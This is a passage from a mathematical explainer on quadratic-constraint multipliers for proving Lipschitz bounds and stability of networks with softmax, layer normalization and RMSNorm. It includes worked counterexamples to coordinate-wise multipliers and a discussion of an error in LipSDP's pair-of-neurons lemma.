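# Multipliers for softmax, layer normalization and RMSNorm: which classes are valid and what they cost

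## Quadratic constraints, multipliers and layers that mix coordinates

Softmax, layer normalization and RMSNorm are operations inside transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Layer normalization and RMSNorm (root mean square normalization) rescale a vector to a standard size before it enters the next layer. Engineers sometimes need to prove something about a network with these layers, for example that a small change of input can never cause a large change of output, or that a controller will always bring a machine back to rest. Testing can't prove this because there are infinitely many inputs. Control theory has a method for proving it that uses *quadratic constraints*, which are quadratic inequalities that every input-output pair of a nonlinear function satisfies.

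Control theorists developed much of the recipe for functions that treat each coordinate of a vector separately. The usual example is ReLU, which applies $\max(0,v)$ to every entry. In softmax, layer normalization and RMSNorm, every output entry depends on every input entry. Little published work treats these layers by name in this setting, so finding out how much of the recipe still applies requires checking what each step assumes about the function.

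### The recipe

The analyst first splits the problem into a linear part and a nonlinearity. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\varphi(W_1x)$, the weight matrices are the linear part and $\varphi$ is the nonlinearity. The same split applies to feedback loops. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) write a recurrent network as a linear system whose output $v(k)$ at time $k$ passes through a fixed function $F$ and comes back as the input $w(k)=F(v(k))$.

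The analyst replaces the nonlinearity with some inequalities that it satisfies. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) explain in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* that whatever holds for everything satisfying the inequalities also holds for the original network, because the network satisfies them too.

What remains is algebra. Stack all the signals of the problem into one vector $z$. Suppose the nonlinearity guarantees $q_1(z)\ge 0,\dots,q_k(z)\ge 0$, where each $q_i$ is a quadratic form, and the goal is to prove $q_0(z)\le 0$. It is enough to find nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$ with

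$$q_0(z)+\sum_{i}\lambda_i q_i(z)\le 0\quad\text{for every vector } z,$$

including vectors that the network could never produce. On the vectors that it can produce, the sum over $i$ is nonnegative, so $q_0(z)$ has to be nonpositive. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. The left side is a quadratic form $z^\top M(\lambda)z$, and it stays nonpositive for every $z$ exactly when the matrix $M(\lambda)$ is negative semidefinite. Since $M$ depends affinely on the weights, the search for weights is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), which a semidefinite program can solve. The *multiplier* is the part that the solver may choose: the weights, or more generally a matrix $T$ that collects them.

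True but loose inequalities give a valid bound that is larger than necessary. If no suitable weights exist, the analyst learns nothing about the network. A false inequality is worse because the solver returns a wrong bound without warning, so a multiplier class must be proved valid before anyone optimizes over it.

Some looseness remains even when every quadratic constraint is used. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes all the quadratic constraints that ReLU satisfies, here on a single input and its output. Exactly two functions satisfy all of them, ReLU and its mirror image $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, because a quadratic form takes the same value at an input-output pair $z$ and at $-z$.

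### One weight per coordinate

Let $\varphi$ be a scalar function with slope in $[0,1]$, meaning that the chord between any two points of its graph has a slope in that range. ReLU and tanh qualify. Take two inputs, and write $\Delta v$ for their difference and $\Delta w$ for the difference of the outputs. The ratio $s=\Delta w/\Delta v$ satisfies $s(1-s)\ge 0$, and multiplying by $\Delta v^2$ gives

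$$\Delta w\,(\Delta v-\Delta w)\ge 0 .$$

The inequality survives at $\Delta v=0$ as well, because a scalar function that gets the same input twice gives the same output twice.

Now apply $\varphi$ to each entry of a vector of width $n$. There are $n$ such inequalities, one per coordinate. Multiply the $i$-th by a weight $\lambda_i\ge 0$, add them up, and collect the weights in a diagonal matrix $T$:

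$$2\,\Delta w^\top T(\Delta v-\Delta w)=\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta w\end{bmatrix}^\top\begin{bmatrix}0&T\\T&-2T\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta w\end{bmatrix}\ge 0 .$$

This $T$ is the *diagonal multiplier*, which is still the most widely used kind. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) uses the version for slopes in a general interval $[k_1,k_2]$, where the blocks become $-2k_1k_2T$, $(k_1+k_2)T$ and $-2T$.

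For the one-hidden-layer network, the goal is a Lipschitz bound: a number $L$ such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the difference of the inputs. Write $\Delta x$ for the difference of the network's inputs, so that $\Delta v=W_1\Delta x$. The condition to check is

$$\begin{bmatrix}-L^2 I & W_1^\top T\\ T W_1 & -2T+W_2^\top W_2\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 .$$

To see why it works, multiply from both sides by the vector with blocks $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$. The result is

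$$\|W_2\Delta w\|^2-L^2\|\Delta x\|^2+2\,\Delta w^\top T(\Delta v-\Delta w)\le 0 .$$

The last term on the left is nonnegative, so $\|W_2\Delta w\|\le L\|\Delta x\|$. Biases cancel in the differences, so $W_2\Delta w$ is the change in the network's output. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as LipSDP, which minimizes $L^2$ subject to this LMI.

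A two-unit example, worked out here by hand, shows how separate weights can tighten the bound. Take $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$ with ReLU in between. One coordinate is stretched and then shrunk, the other is shrunk and then stretched, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the norms of the two matrices gives the bound 4. With $T=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac14,4)$ the LMI holds at $L=1$, so the diagonal multiplier gives the exact constant. If both coordinates have to share a single weight, $T=\lambda I$, the best choice is $\lambda=\tfrac{17}{8}$ and the bound is $L=\tfrac{17}{8}$, a little over twice the true constant. A layer that doesn't allow separate weights can therefore make the bound much looser, even when it remains valid.

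The size of such a problem is given by its number of *decision variables* and its *LMI dimension*. The decision variables are the unknowns that the solver chooses, here $L^2$ and the free entries of $T$. The LMI dimension is the number of rows of the matrix whose sign the solver has to check, here the input width plus the hidden width. The example has three decision variables (two if the coordinates share a weight) and dimension four. At width 768, the token width of GPT-2 small according to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), a diagonal $T$ has 768 free entries and a full symmetric $T$ has 295,296, but the LMI dimension is the same for both. The solver needs more computation as either number grows, and according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), even the diagonal version scales badly to deep and wide networks.

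The same multiplier serves for stability. Take the loop $x(k+1)=Ax(k)+Bw(k)$, $v(k)=Cx(k)$, $w(k)=\varphi(v(k))$ with $\varphi(0)=0$, and look for a positive definite matrix $P$ and a diagonal $T$ with

$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top PA-P & A^\top PB+C^\top T\\ B^\top PA+TC & B^\top PB-2T\end{bmatrix}\prec 0 .$$

Multiplying by the vector with blocks $x(k)$ and $w(k)$ shows that the stored energy $V(x)=x^\top Px$ changes by less than $-2w^\top T(v-w)$ in each step. This bound is at most zero, so the energy falls until the state reaches the origin. This is a simplified form of the condition that Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2026) prove, which also allows outside disturbances and bounds their effect. The entries of $P$ are decision variables too.

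### Any two inputs, or one input and an equilibrium

The two proofs require different constraints, although this is hard to see from the algebra. The Lipschitz proof requires an *incremental constraint*, which is an inequality relating the difference between any two inputs to the difference between their outputs. The stability proof only requires the inequality to hold when one of the two inputs is the equilibrium, which is usually shifted to the origin. This is a *constraint about a fixed point*.

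Every incremental constraint is also a constraint about a fixed point, since one of the two inputs can be the equilibrium. The converse is false, and the original LipSDP paper contains an error of this kind. It allowed $T$ to be non-diagonal by adding terms $\lambda_{ij}(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector, on the grounds that the same scalar function acts on every coordinate, so coordinate $i$ can be compared with coordinate $j$. This is correct for constraints about the origin. With $w=\varphi(v)$, the difference $w_1-w_2$ is the rise of a chord of $\varphi$ between $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the slope bound applies to it. In an incremental constraint, the corresponding quantity is $\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2$, which involves four points of the graph and need not be the rise of any chord.

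Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error with a two-unit ReLU layer. The inputs $(0,1)$ and $(-1.5,0)$ give $\Delta v=(1.5,\,1)$ and $\Delta w=(0,1)$. With $T=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$, the quadratic form should be nonnegative but equals $-3$. (The paper prints $-2$, but only the sign matters.) They also built a small tanh network that approximates a cosine, with a maximum slope of about 1. For that network $W_1^\top T=0$ and the lower right block is $-T$, so the LMI holds for any $L$, however close to zero, including values below the true slope. The safe version of LipSDP keeps $T$ diagonal. Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2024) derived valid incremental constraints for ReLU beyond the diagonal ones, but these have a different form.

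The counterexample also matters for stability proofs. If $(-1.5,0)$ is the equilibrium of a loop, the coupled constraint fails about that equilibrium too. Shifting an equilibrium to the origin replaces $\varphi$ in coordinate $i$ by $\varphi(v_i^\ast+\cdot)-\varphi(v_i^\ast)$, where $v_i^\ast$ is the coordinate's value at the equilibrium. If these values differ, the shifted functions generally differ too, and the argument that relies on every coordinate having the same function no longer applies. The argument remains valid when all coordinates of the equilibrium are equal, as in the standard case of an equilibrium at the origin.

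### Comparing across time and across coordinates

Where repetition does hold, it permits much richer multipliers than the diagonal ones. The idea began with time. A nondecreasing scalar function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0)=0$ acts on a signal $v(k)$ of finite energy and produces $w(k)$. The output then correlates with its own input at least as strongly as with a delayed copy of it:

$$\sum_k w(k)\,v(k)\;\ge\;\sum_k w(k)\,v(k-j)\quad\text{for every lag } j .$$

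Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives the continuous-time version in a few lines from the convexity of the integral of $\varphi$. Adding such inequalities over many lags gives a *Zames–Falb multiplier*. When $\varphi$ has slope in $[0,1]$, the constraint reads

$$\sum_k w(k)\sum_j m_j\,\bigl[v(k-j)-w(k-j)\bigr]\ge 0 .$$

*Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) gives the conditions on the lag weights: $m_j\le 0$ for $j\ne 0$, and $\sum_j|m_j|<2m_0$ over all $j$, so the central weight $m_0$ is larger than the sum of the other weights' magnitudes. If $\varphi$ is odd, the weights at nonzero lags may have either sign. The lags may also be negative, which means comparing with future inputs, because the multiplier is used only in the proof and doesn't have to be causal. *Zames–Falb multipliers for absolute stability* (Carrasco, Turner and Heath, 2016) traces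 the class to R. P. O'Shea, who proposed it in 1966, two years before George Zames and Peter Falb made it rigorous.

The same comparison works between coordinates when one scalar function acts on all of them. The valid matrices are the *doubly hyperdominant* ones, whose off-diagonal entries are nonpositive and whose row and column sums are all nonnegative. For any such $Q$, symmetric or not, and any $\varphi$ with slope in $[0,1]$ and $\varphi(0)=0$,

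$$w^\top Q\,(v-w)\ge 0 .$$

The matrix $(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$ from the counterexample belongs to this class, with all row sums equal to zero. Multipliers can also mix coordinates across time steps. The 2026 paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues uses matrices $Q_{-N},\dots,Q_N$, one for each lag up to $N$ in either direction. All entries must be nonpositive except the diagonal of $Q_0$, and the sum of the matrices must have nonnegative row and column sums. These constraints are relative to a fixed point and assume that the same scalar function acts on every coordinate at every time step.

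### Three layers that mix coordinates

Softmax takes a vector $x$ of $n$ scores to the vector $p$ with entries

$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{x_j}} .$$

Softmax has no stabilizing constant and no learned parameters. In a transformer it is part of attention, which mixes information from different tokens (the pieces of text that the network processes), and each $p_i$ is the weight given to one token. At the origin, every output coordinate is $1/n$ rather than zero, so a constraint about a fixed point has to use the deviations of both input and output from their equilibrium values.

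Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. With the centring matrix $P=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, Ataei writes it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=g\odot\frac{Px}{\sqrt{\|Px\|^2/n+\varepsilon}}+b .$$

Here $g$ is a learned gain, $b$ a learned bias, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed dropping the centring to save computation, and found comparable performance on the tasks they tried, with running times 7% to 64% shorter. RMSNorm is what remains:

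$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=g\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n+\varepsilon}} .$$

Their formula had no $\varepsilon$, but implementations add one inside the root, as PyTorch's *RMSNorm* documentation shows. The theory needs this term because without it the function is undefined at the origin and its slope grows without limit nearby. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives a bound of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ on the slope of layer normalization with $\varepsilon$, before the gain. This is about 316 for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. Both normalization layers usually act on each token separately, as *LEMON* (2023) notes, so a network with $m$ tokens contains $m$ copies of the same vector-valued function, called a *repeated block*.

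The gain and bias form an affine map, so the analyst can move them into the next weight matrix and look for multipliers for the normalized part alone.

The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, shows how each layer mixes. For an elementwise nonlinearity it is diagonal. For softmax, differentiating $\log p_i=x_i-\log\sum_k e^{x_k}$ with respect to $x_j$ gives $\partial p_i/\partial x_j=p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. In matrix form,

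$$J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

The off-diagonal entries are $-p_ip_j$. Softmax outputs are positive, so for $n\ge 2$ these entries are strictly negative at every input, and raising one score lowers all the other weights. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that $u^\top Ju$ is the variance of the entries of $u$ under the probabilities $p$, so $J$ is positive semidefinite, and $J\mathbf 1=0$ because a constant has no variance. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the norm of $J$ is at most $\tfrac12$, where many earlier papers had used the bound 1. The norm approaches $\tfrac12$ when two scores tie far above the rest.

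For layer normalization, let $c=Px$ be the centred input and $r=\sqrt{\|c\|^2/n+\varepsilon}$. Leaving out the gain, the Jacobian and its off-diagonal entries are

$$J=\frac1r\Bigl(P-\frac{cc^\top}{n r^2}\Bigr),\qquad J_{ij}=-\frac{1}{nr}\Bigl(1+\frac{c_ic_j}{r^2}\Bigr)\quad(i\ne j),$$

a rearrangement of the formula in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026). An off-diagonal entry vanishes only if $c_ic_j$ happens to equal $-r^2$ exactly. When all inputs are equal, $c=0$ and every off-diagonal entry is $-1/(n\sqrt\varepsilon)$.

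For RMSNorm, again without the gain, the centring disappears. With $r=\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n+\varepsilon}$,

$$J=\frac1r\Bigl(I-\frac{xx^\top}{n r^2}\Bigr),\qquad J_{ij}=-\frac{x_ix_j}{n r^3}\quad(i\ne j),$$

which matches the entries in *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025). These are nonzero whenever both inputs are. The layer is steep across the direction of $x$, with slope $1/r$, and almost flat along it, with slope $\varepsilon/r^3$, because lengthening a vector barely changes its normalized version. Putting the gain back multiplies row $i$ of either normalization Jacobian by $g_i$, and the matrix is then no longer symmetric in general.

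Off-diagonal entries of order $1/n$ still matter in a wide layer, because each row has $n-1$ of them. For softmax and layer normalization, $J\mathbf 1=0$, so the off-diagonal entries in each row sum to exactly minus the diagonal entry at any width.

Other layers that mix coordinates have needed their own constraints. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) develops them for MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder activations, the first two of which sort entries within small groups. Softmax and the normalizations mix the whole vector smoothly, and the scalar derivation first fails for them at the step where $\Delta v_i=0$ implies $\Delta w_i=0$. If an off-diagonal entry $J_{ij}$ is nonzero, changing input $j$ can change output $i$ while input $i$ stays fixed.

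## Counterexamples to coordinate-by-coordinate multipliers

Two scores are enough to see this failure in numbers. Softmax takes the scores $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,\,0.5)$. If the second score rises to 1, the output becomes about $(0.269,\,0.731)$, so the differences are

$$\Delta x=(0,\,1),\qquad \Delta p\approx(-0.231,\;0.231).$$

The first output fell although its own score did not change. An elementwise function with slope in $[0,1]$ satisfies $\Delta p_i(\Delta x_i-\Delta p_i)\ge 0$ in each coordinate. Here the two products are about $-0.053$ and $0.178$. A wider slope interval wouldn't help, because no finite slope gives a nonzero change in output for zero change in input. The products sum to $0.124$, and this sum is nonnegative for every pair of inputs because softmax is the gradient of a convex function.

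A diagonal multiplier puts a weight on each product $\Delta y_i(\Delta x_i - \Delta y_i)$ before adding them, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences between two score vectors and between their softmax outputs. The constraint requires the total to be nonnegative. The pair $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ allows unequal weights, as long as the first weight is at most 3.3 times the second. But adding the same constant to all scores leaves softmax unchanged, so $(-2,-1)$ gives the same output as $(0,1)$. For the pair $(0,0)$ and $(-2,-1)$, the products are $0.409$ and $-0.284$. With weights 1 and 2, the total is $-0.160$, which violates the constraint.

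### Two meanings of "slope-restricted"

In their 2019 paper on safety verification, Fazlyab and colleagues list softmax among the functions that are "slope-restricted in [0,1]". This is correct under their definition, which for a vector-valued function is a single inequality:

$$(\Delta p-\alpha\,\Delta x)^\top(\Delta p-\beta\,\Delta x)\le 0 .$$

With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$ it becomes $\Delta p^\top(\Delta x-\Delta p)\ge 0$. This inequality sums over the coordinates and allows one weight for the whole layer. The LipSDP paper by Fazlyab and colleagues also gives softmax a single weight. But *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* uses the same phrase for a map in which every entry separately has a bounded slope, and softmax does not meet that definition.

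Confusing the two can produce a badly wrong bound. Take a network with one input $t$, scores $(0,t)$, and the first softmax weight as its output, so $f(t)=1/(1+e^t)$. Its steepest slope is $\tfrac14$, at $t=0$. In the notation of LipSDP, $W_1=(0,1)^\top$ and $W_2=(1,0)$. Someone who reads "slope-restricted" coordinate by coordinate may choose $T=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,0)$. Then $W_1^\top T=0$ and $-2T+W_2^\top W_2=0$, and the LMI reduces to

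$$\begin{bmatrix}-L^2&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0 ,$$

which holds for $L=0$. The solver would certify that the network is constant. The false step is easy to find here: the first score never moves, so the coordinate-wise reading implies that the first output never moves either.

With one weight for both coordinates, the same LMI gives the valid bound $L=\tfrac12$. The bound improves to the exact value $\tfrac14$ if the constraint uses the sharper inequality $\Delta p^\top(\Delta x-2\Delta p)\ge 0$, which Nair derives from the Lipschitz constant $\tfrac12$.

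### Softmax leaves one free weight

Perhaps a non-diagonal matrix could do better than a single weight. Suppose $T$ is symmetric and

$$\Delta p^\top T(\Delta x-\Delta p)\ge 0\quad\text{for every pair of inputs.}$$

Then $T=\lambda I+s\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ for some $\lambda\ge 0$ and some real $s$. The proof is short algebra, worked out here in two steps.

Adding a constant $c$ to every entry of one input leaves the outputs unchanged but turns $\Delta x$ into $\Delta x+c\mathbf 1$, which changes the left side by $c\,\Delta p^\top T\mathbf 1$. Since $c$ can be any real number, the left side stays nonnegative only if $\Delta p^\top T\mathbf 1=0$. Differences of softmax outputs span the space of vectors whose entries sum to zero, so $T\mathbf 1$ is perpendicular to that space and must be a multiple of $\mathbf 1$. If $T$ is diagonal, the entries of $T\mathbf 1$ are the weights, so the weights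 are all equal and the diagonal class reduces to $\lambda I$.

The remaining step is for the off-diagonal entries. Let the two inputs approach each other along a direction $u$. Then $\Delta p$ is close to a small multiple of $Ju$, where $J$ is the softmax Jacobian, and the constraint becomes

$$u^\top J\,T\,(I-J)\,u\ge 0\quad\text{for every } u .$$

Now let scores $i$ and $j$ tie far above the rest, so the output approaches $\tfrac12$ in those two places and zero elsewhere. Softmax never produces an exact zero, as Nair points out in correcting an earlier proof, so this is a limit rather than an input. The inequality survives the limit because its left side depends continuously on $J$. Write $q=(e_i-e_j)/\sqrt2$. The Jacobian tends to $\tfrac12qq^\top$. Split $u$ into $aq+w$ with $w$ perpendicular to $q$, and the inequality becomes

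$$\tfrac14a^2\,q^\top Tq+\tfrac12a\,q^\top Tw\ge 0 .$$

If $q^\top Tw$ were nonzero for some $w$, a large multiple of $w$ with the right sign would make the left side negative. So $Tq$ has no component perpendicular to $q$, which means that $e_i-e_j$ is an eigenvector of $T$ for every pair $i,j$.

All these eigenvectors share one eigenvalue $\lambda$. To show this, we apply $T$ to both sides of $e_i-e_k=(e_i-e_j)+(e_j-e_k)$ and compare the coefficients of $e_i$, $e_j$ and $e_k$, which match only if the three eigenvalues are equal. The shared eigenvalue is nonnegative because $q^\top Tq\ge 0$. Since $T\mathbf 1\propto\mathbf 1$ as well, $T=\lambda I+s\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$.

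The term with $s$ is zero on every true pair because the entries of $\Delta p$ sum to zero, so $s$ may have either sign. The term can still help the solver, which has to check vectors that violate this constraint. Replacing the slope bound 1 with $\tfrac12$ doesn't enlarge the class, because both steps still hold with $\Delta x-2\Delta p$ in place of $\Delta x-\Delta p$.

With three scores, the pair coupling $T=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$ satisfies $T\mathbf 1=0$, so it passes the first step, but the second step excludes it. When the scores move from $(0,-10,0)$ to $(1,-7,0)$, the second score rises by more than the first, but the first output rises by about $0.231$ while the second stays negligible. The constraint fails because its value is $0.231\times(-2-0.231)\approx-0.51$.

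Separate weights remain invalid even when the inputs are restricted to a small region. The constant $c$ can be much larger than the rest of $\Delta x$ even when both are tiny, so the first step works inside any open set of inputs. It also works when one of the two inputs is fixed, so separate weights fail in stability proofs too. The eigenvector step, however, requires two nearby inputs close to an extreme tie, so for three or more scores some non-diagonal matrices near $\lambda I$ remain valid on a bounded region.

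### RMSNorm and layer normalization

RMSNorm has no invariance to adding a constant, but far from the origin it has something similar: lengthening the input barely changes the output. Take $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and move the input from $(10,10)$ to $(21,20)$. The output moves from about $(1,1)$ to about $(1.024,\,0.975)$. The second input doubled and its output fell. RMSNorm's steepest slope is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the constraint to test is

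$$\Delta y^\top T(\Delta x-\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Delta y)\ge 0 .$$

The coordinate products are about $0.265$ and $-0.247$. Their sum is barely positive, and with weights 1 and 2 the total is $-0.229$.

The general result follows from the Jacobian at large norm. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes the Jacobian without $\varepsilon$ as a projection that removes the component along $x$, divided by the root mean square of $x$. With $\varepsilon$ this is the limit. Let $x$ grow along a unit vector $q$, and let $r=\sqrt{\|x\|^2/n+\varepsilon}$ as before. Then $rJ$ tends to $I-qq^\top$ while $J$ itself tends to zero. For two nearby inputs the constraint reads $u^\top JT(I-\sqrt\varepsilon J)u\ge 0$. Multiply by $r$ and take the limit:

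$$u^\top(I-qq^\top)\,T\,u\ge 0\quad\text{for every } u .$$

With $u=w+aq$ and $w$ perpendicular to $q$, the condition becomes $w^\top Tw+a\,w^\top Tq\ge 0$ for every real $a$, so $w^\top Tq=0$. This holds for every such $w$, so $q$ is an eigenvector of $T$. Since $q$ was an arbitrary direction, every nonzero vector is an eigenvector, and $T$ must equal $\lambda I$. Even an all-ones term is ruled out. This result applies to incremental constraints, and RMSNorm admits a larger class of multipliers for constraints about the origin.

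One might object that real inputs have bounded norm. At finite norm the Jacobian keeps a small slope along $q$, which is $\kappa=\varepsilon/r^2$ times the slope across it. For unit vectors $w$ and $q$, the requirement $w^\top Tq=0$ then relaxes to approximately

$$(w^\top Tq)^2\le 4\kappa\,(w^\top Tw)(q^\top Tq).$$

For a diagonal $T$, the largest weight can therefore exceed the smallest by a fraction of at most about $4\sqrt\varepsilon/r$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and inputs that reach $r=1$, this is 1.3%, which hardly justifies the extra decision variables. Some tokens in trained transformers reach much larger $r$. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that tokens with massive activations reduce the gradients passed back through RMSNorm because of the factor $1/r$.

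If the gain $g$ stays inside the layer, it multiplies the Jacobian by $\mathrm{diag}(g)$, and the same argument gives $\mathrm{diag}(g)\,T=\lambda I$. For nonzero gains, the weights are therefore $\lambda/g_i$. They differ between coordinates, but the trained gains fix their ratios, so the solver still has only one free variable, $\lambda$.

*Chaos in reason* notes that layer normalization behaves like RMSNorm on the centred input. As with softmax, its output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every input entry. The shift argument shows that $T\mathbf 1$ is a multiple of $\mathbf 1$, and the large-norm argument shows that every vector with entries summing to zero is an eigenvector of $T$. Therefore $T=\lambda I+s\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, the same class as for softmax.

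### The LipSDP lemma on pairs of neurons

The error in LipSDP concerned an elementwise layer, where a separate weight for each neuron is valid but the weights it added for pairs of neurons were not. Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions, with one weight per layer, per neuron, or per pair of neurons. The number of decision variables grows from the number of layers in the first version to the order of $n^2$ in the third. The pair version relies on the lemma that wrongly allows a non-diagonal $T$, and the paper states both of its main theorems for this larger class.

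A ReLU layer with two units refutes the lemma with smaller numbers than the counterexample by Pauli and colleagues. Let the first input move from 0 to 1 and the second from $-1$ to 0. Both inputs change by 1. The first output rises from 0 to 1, and the second stays at 0. With $T=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$,

$$2\,\Delta w^\top T(\Delta v-\Delta w)=2\,(1-0)\bigl[(1-1)-(1-0)\bigr]=-2 .$$

Two neurons with the same incoming weights but different biases always receive the same change, at different points on the curve.

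The same coupling is valid when it compares an input with the origin. At $v=(1,0)$ the output is $(1,0)$, and $(w_1-w_2)\bigl[(v_1-v_2)-(w_1-w_2)\bigr]=1\times(1-1)=0$. At $v=(0,-1)$ both outputs are zero, so the expression is also zero. Both inputs satisfy the inequality even though their difference violates it, which is possible because the inequality is quadratic. The chord argument extends the inequality relative to the origin to every input and every $\varphi$ with slope in $[0,1]$ and $\varphi(0)=0$. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) states that the doubly hyperdominant matrices are the largest class valid for all such functions.

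The matrices were sound, but the lemma applied them to the wrong vectors. According to *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020), the matrices came from earlier work on the stability of systems with repeated nonlinearities, such as recurrent networks. The safety verification paper, which shares three authors with LipSDP, states the coupling correctly, for a single input and its output.

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the pair version gave bounds almost equal to a naive lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Because the lemma is false, the computed number may lie below the true constant, so this closeness is not evidence of accuracy, although it seemed to be at the time.

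Not all later papers adopted the correction to diagonal $T$. *Novel Quadratic Constraints* adopts it in a footnote. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), published two years after the counterexample, still allows a banded or fully dense $T$, but the standard proof covers only its sparsest setting, where $T$ is diagonal. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses the pair terms in their valid form, applied to the inputs and outputs themselves.

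Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2024) at first conjectured that ReLU satisfies no incremental constraints beyond the diagonal ones, and then found examples in which the complete set gives tighter bounds. Those examples led them to a new inequality for any two coordinates:

$$(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2+2\,\Delta w_i\,\Delta w_j\ge 0 .$$

If $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta v_j$ have the same sign, so do the output changes, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, the slope bound gives $\Delta w_i\Delta w_j\ge\Delta v_i\Delta v_j$, and the left side is at least $\Delta v_i^2+\Delta v_j^2$. This inequality couples neurons but does not have the form $\Delta w^\top T(\Delta v-\Delta w)$, so the counterexample does not apply to it.

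### Rewriting a layer as elementwise pieces

Since elementwise functions permit separate weights, an analyst might try to build the coupled layer out of them. MaxMin is a good test. It returns the larger of two numbers followed by the smaller, and sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints* writes it exactly with two ReLUs:

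$$y_1=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y_2=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

With a free nonnegative weight on each ReLU, LipSDP gives $L^2=2$ at best for this network. The certified bound is therefore $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, although the map's Lipschitz constant is 1.

The rewriting is exact, so the loss comes from the separate slope inequalities, which omit the relation between the two ReLUs. If $\Delta x=(0,1)$, the two ReLU inputs change by $-1$ and $1$. Each slope inequality allows its ReLU's output to stay unchanged. If both outputs stay unchanged, then $\Delta y=(1,1)$, which is $\sqrt2$ times as long as $\Delta x$. No choice of weights can exclude this case, because both products $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)$ are zero. It can't happen in the real network, because the two ReLUs receive opposite inputs $z$ and $-z$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, their outputs can't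 both stay unchanged when $z$ changes.

The looseness accumulates with depth. *Novel Quadratic Constraints* compares three upper bounds on MaxMin networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. One uses constraints made for MaxMin, one uses the ReLU rewriting, and one simply multiplies the norms of the weight matrices:

| Network | MaxMin constraints | ReLU rewriting | Product of norms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
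| 2 layers, 32 units each | 38.6 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| 5 layers, 32 units each | 225 | 388 | 298 |
| 8 layers, 64 units each | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |

On the two deeper networks, the rewriting does worse than the product of norms, which requires no semidefinite program. On the eight-layer network it also took 1,426 seconds, compared with 116 seconds for the MaxMin constraints.

Softmax has a rewriting of its own. Let $\ell=\log\sum_j e^{x_j}$, so that $p_i=e^{x_i-\ell}$. The exponents are negative, and there the exponential has slope between 0 and 1. Each coordinate therefore satisfies

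$$\Delta p_i\,(\Delta x_i-\Delta\ell-\Delta p_i)\ge 0$$

and may have its own weight $\lambda_i$. In the opening example $\Delta\ell\approx0.620$, and the two products are $0.090$ and $0.034$, both positive. But $\Delta\ell$ is now an extra signal, and the solver has to know how it moves. Suppose the solver knows only that the entries of $\Delta p$ sum to zero. Then $\Delta\ell$ enters the quadratic form only through products with other signals, never as a square. Such a form can stay nonpositive for every $\Delta\ell$ only if those products cancel, and they cancel only when all the $\lambda_i$ are equal. Separate weights would require a further constraint that limits $\Delta\ell$, such as $\Delta\ell^2\le\|\Delta x\|^2$.

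Comparing two coordinates removes the extra signal, because $(x_i-\ell)-(x_j-\ell)=x_i-x_j$. The ReLU inequality of Vahedi Noori and colleagues uses only the slope bound and the difference between two inputs, so it carries over to softmax:

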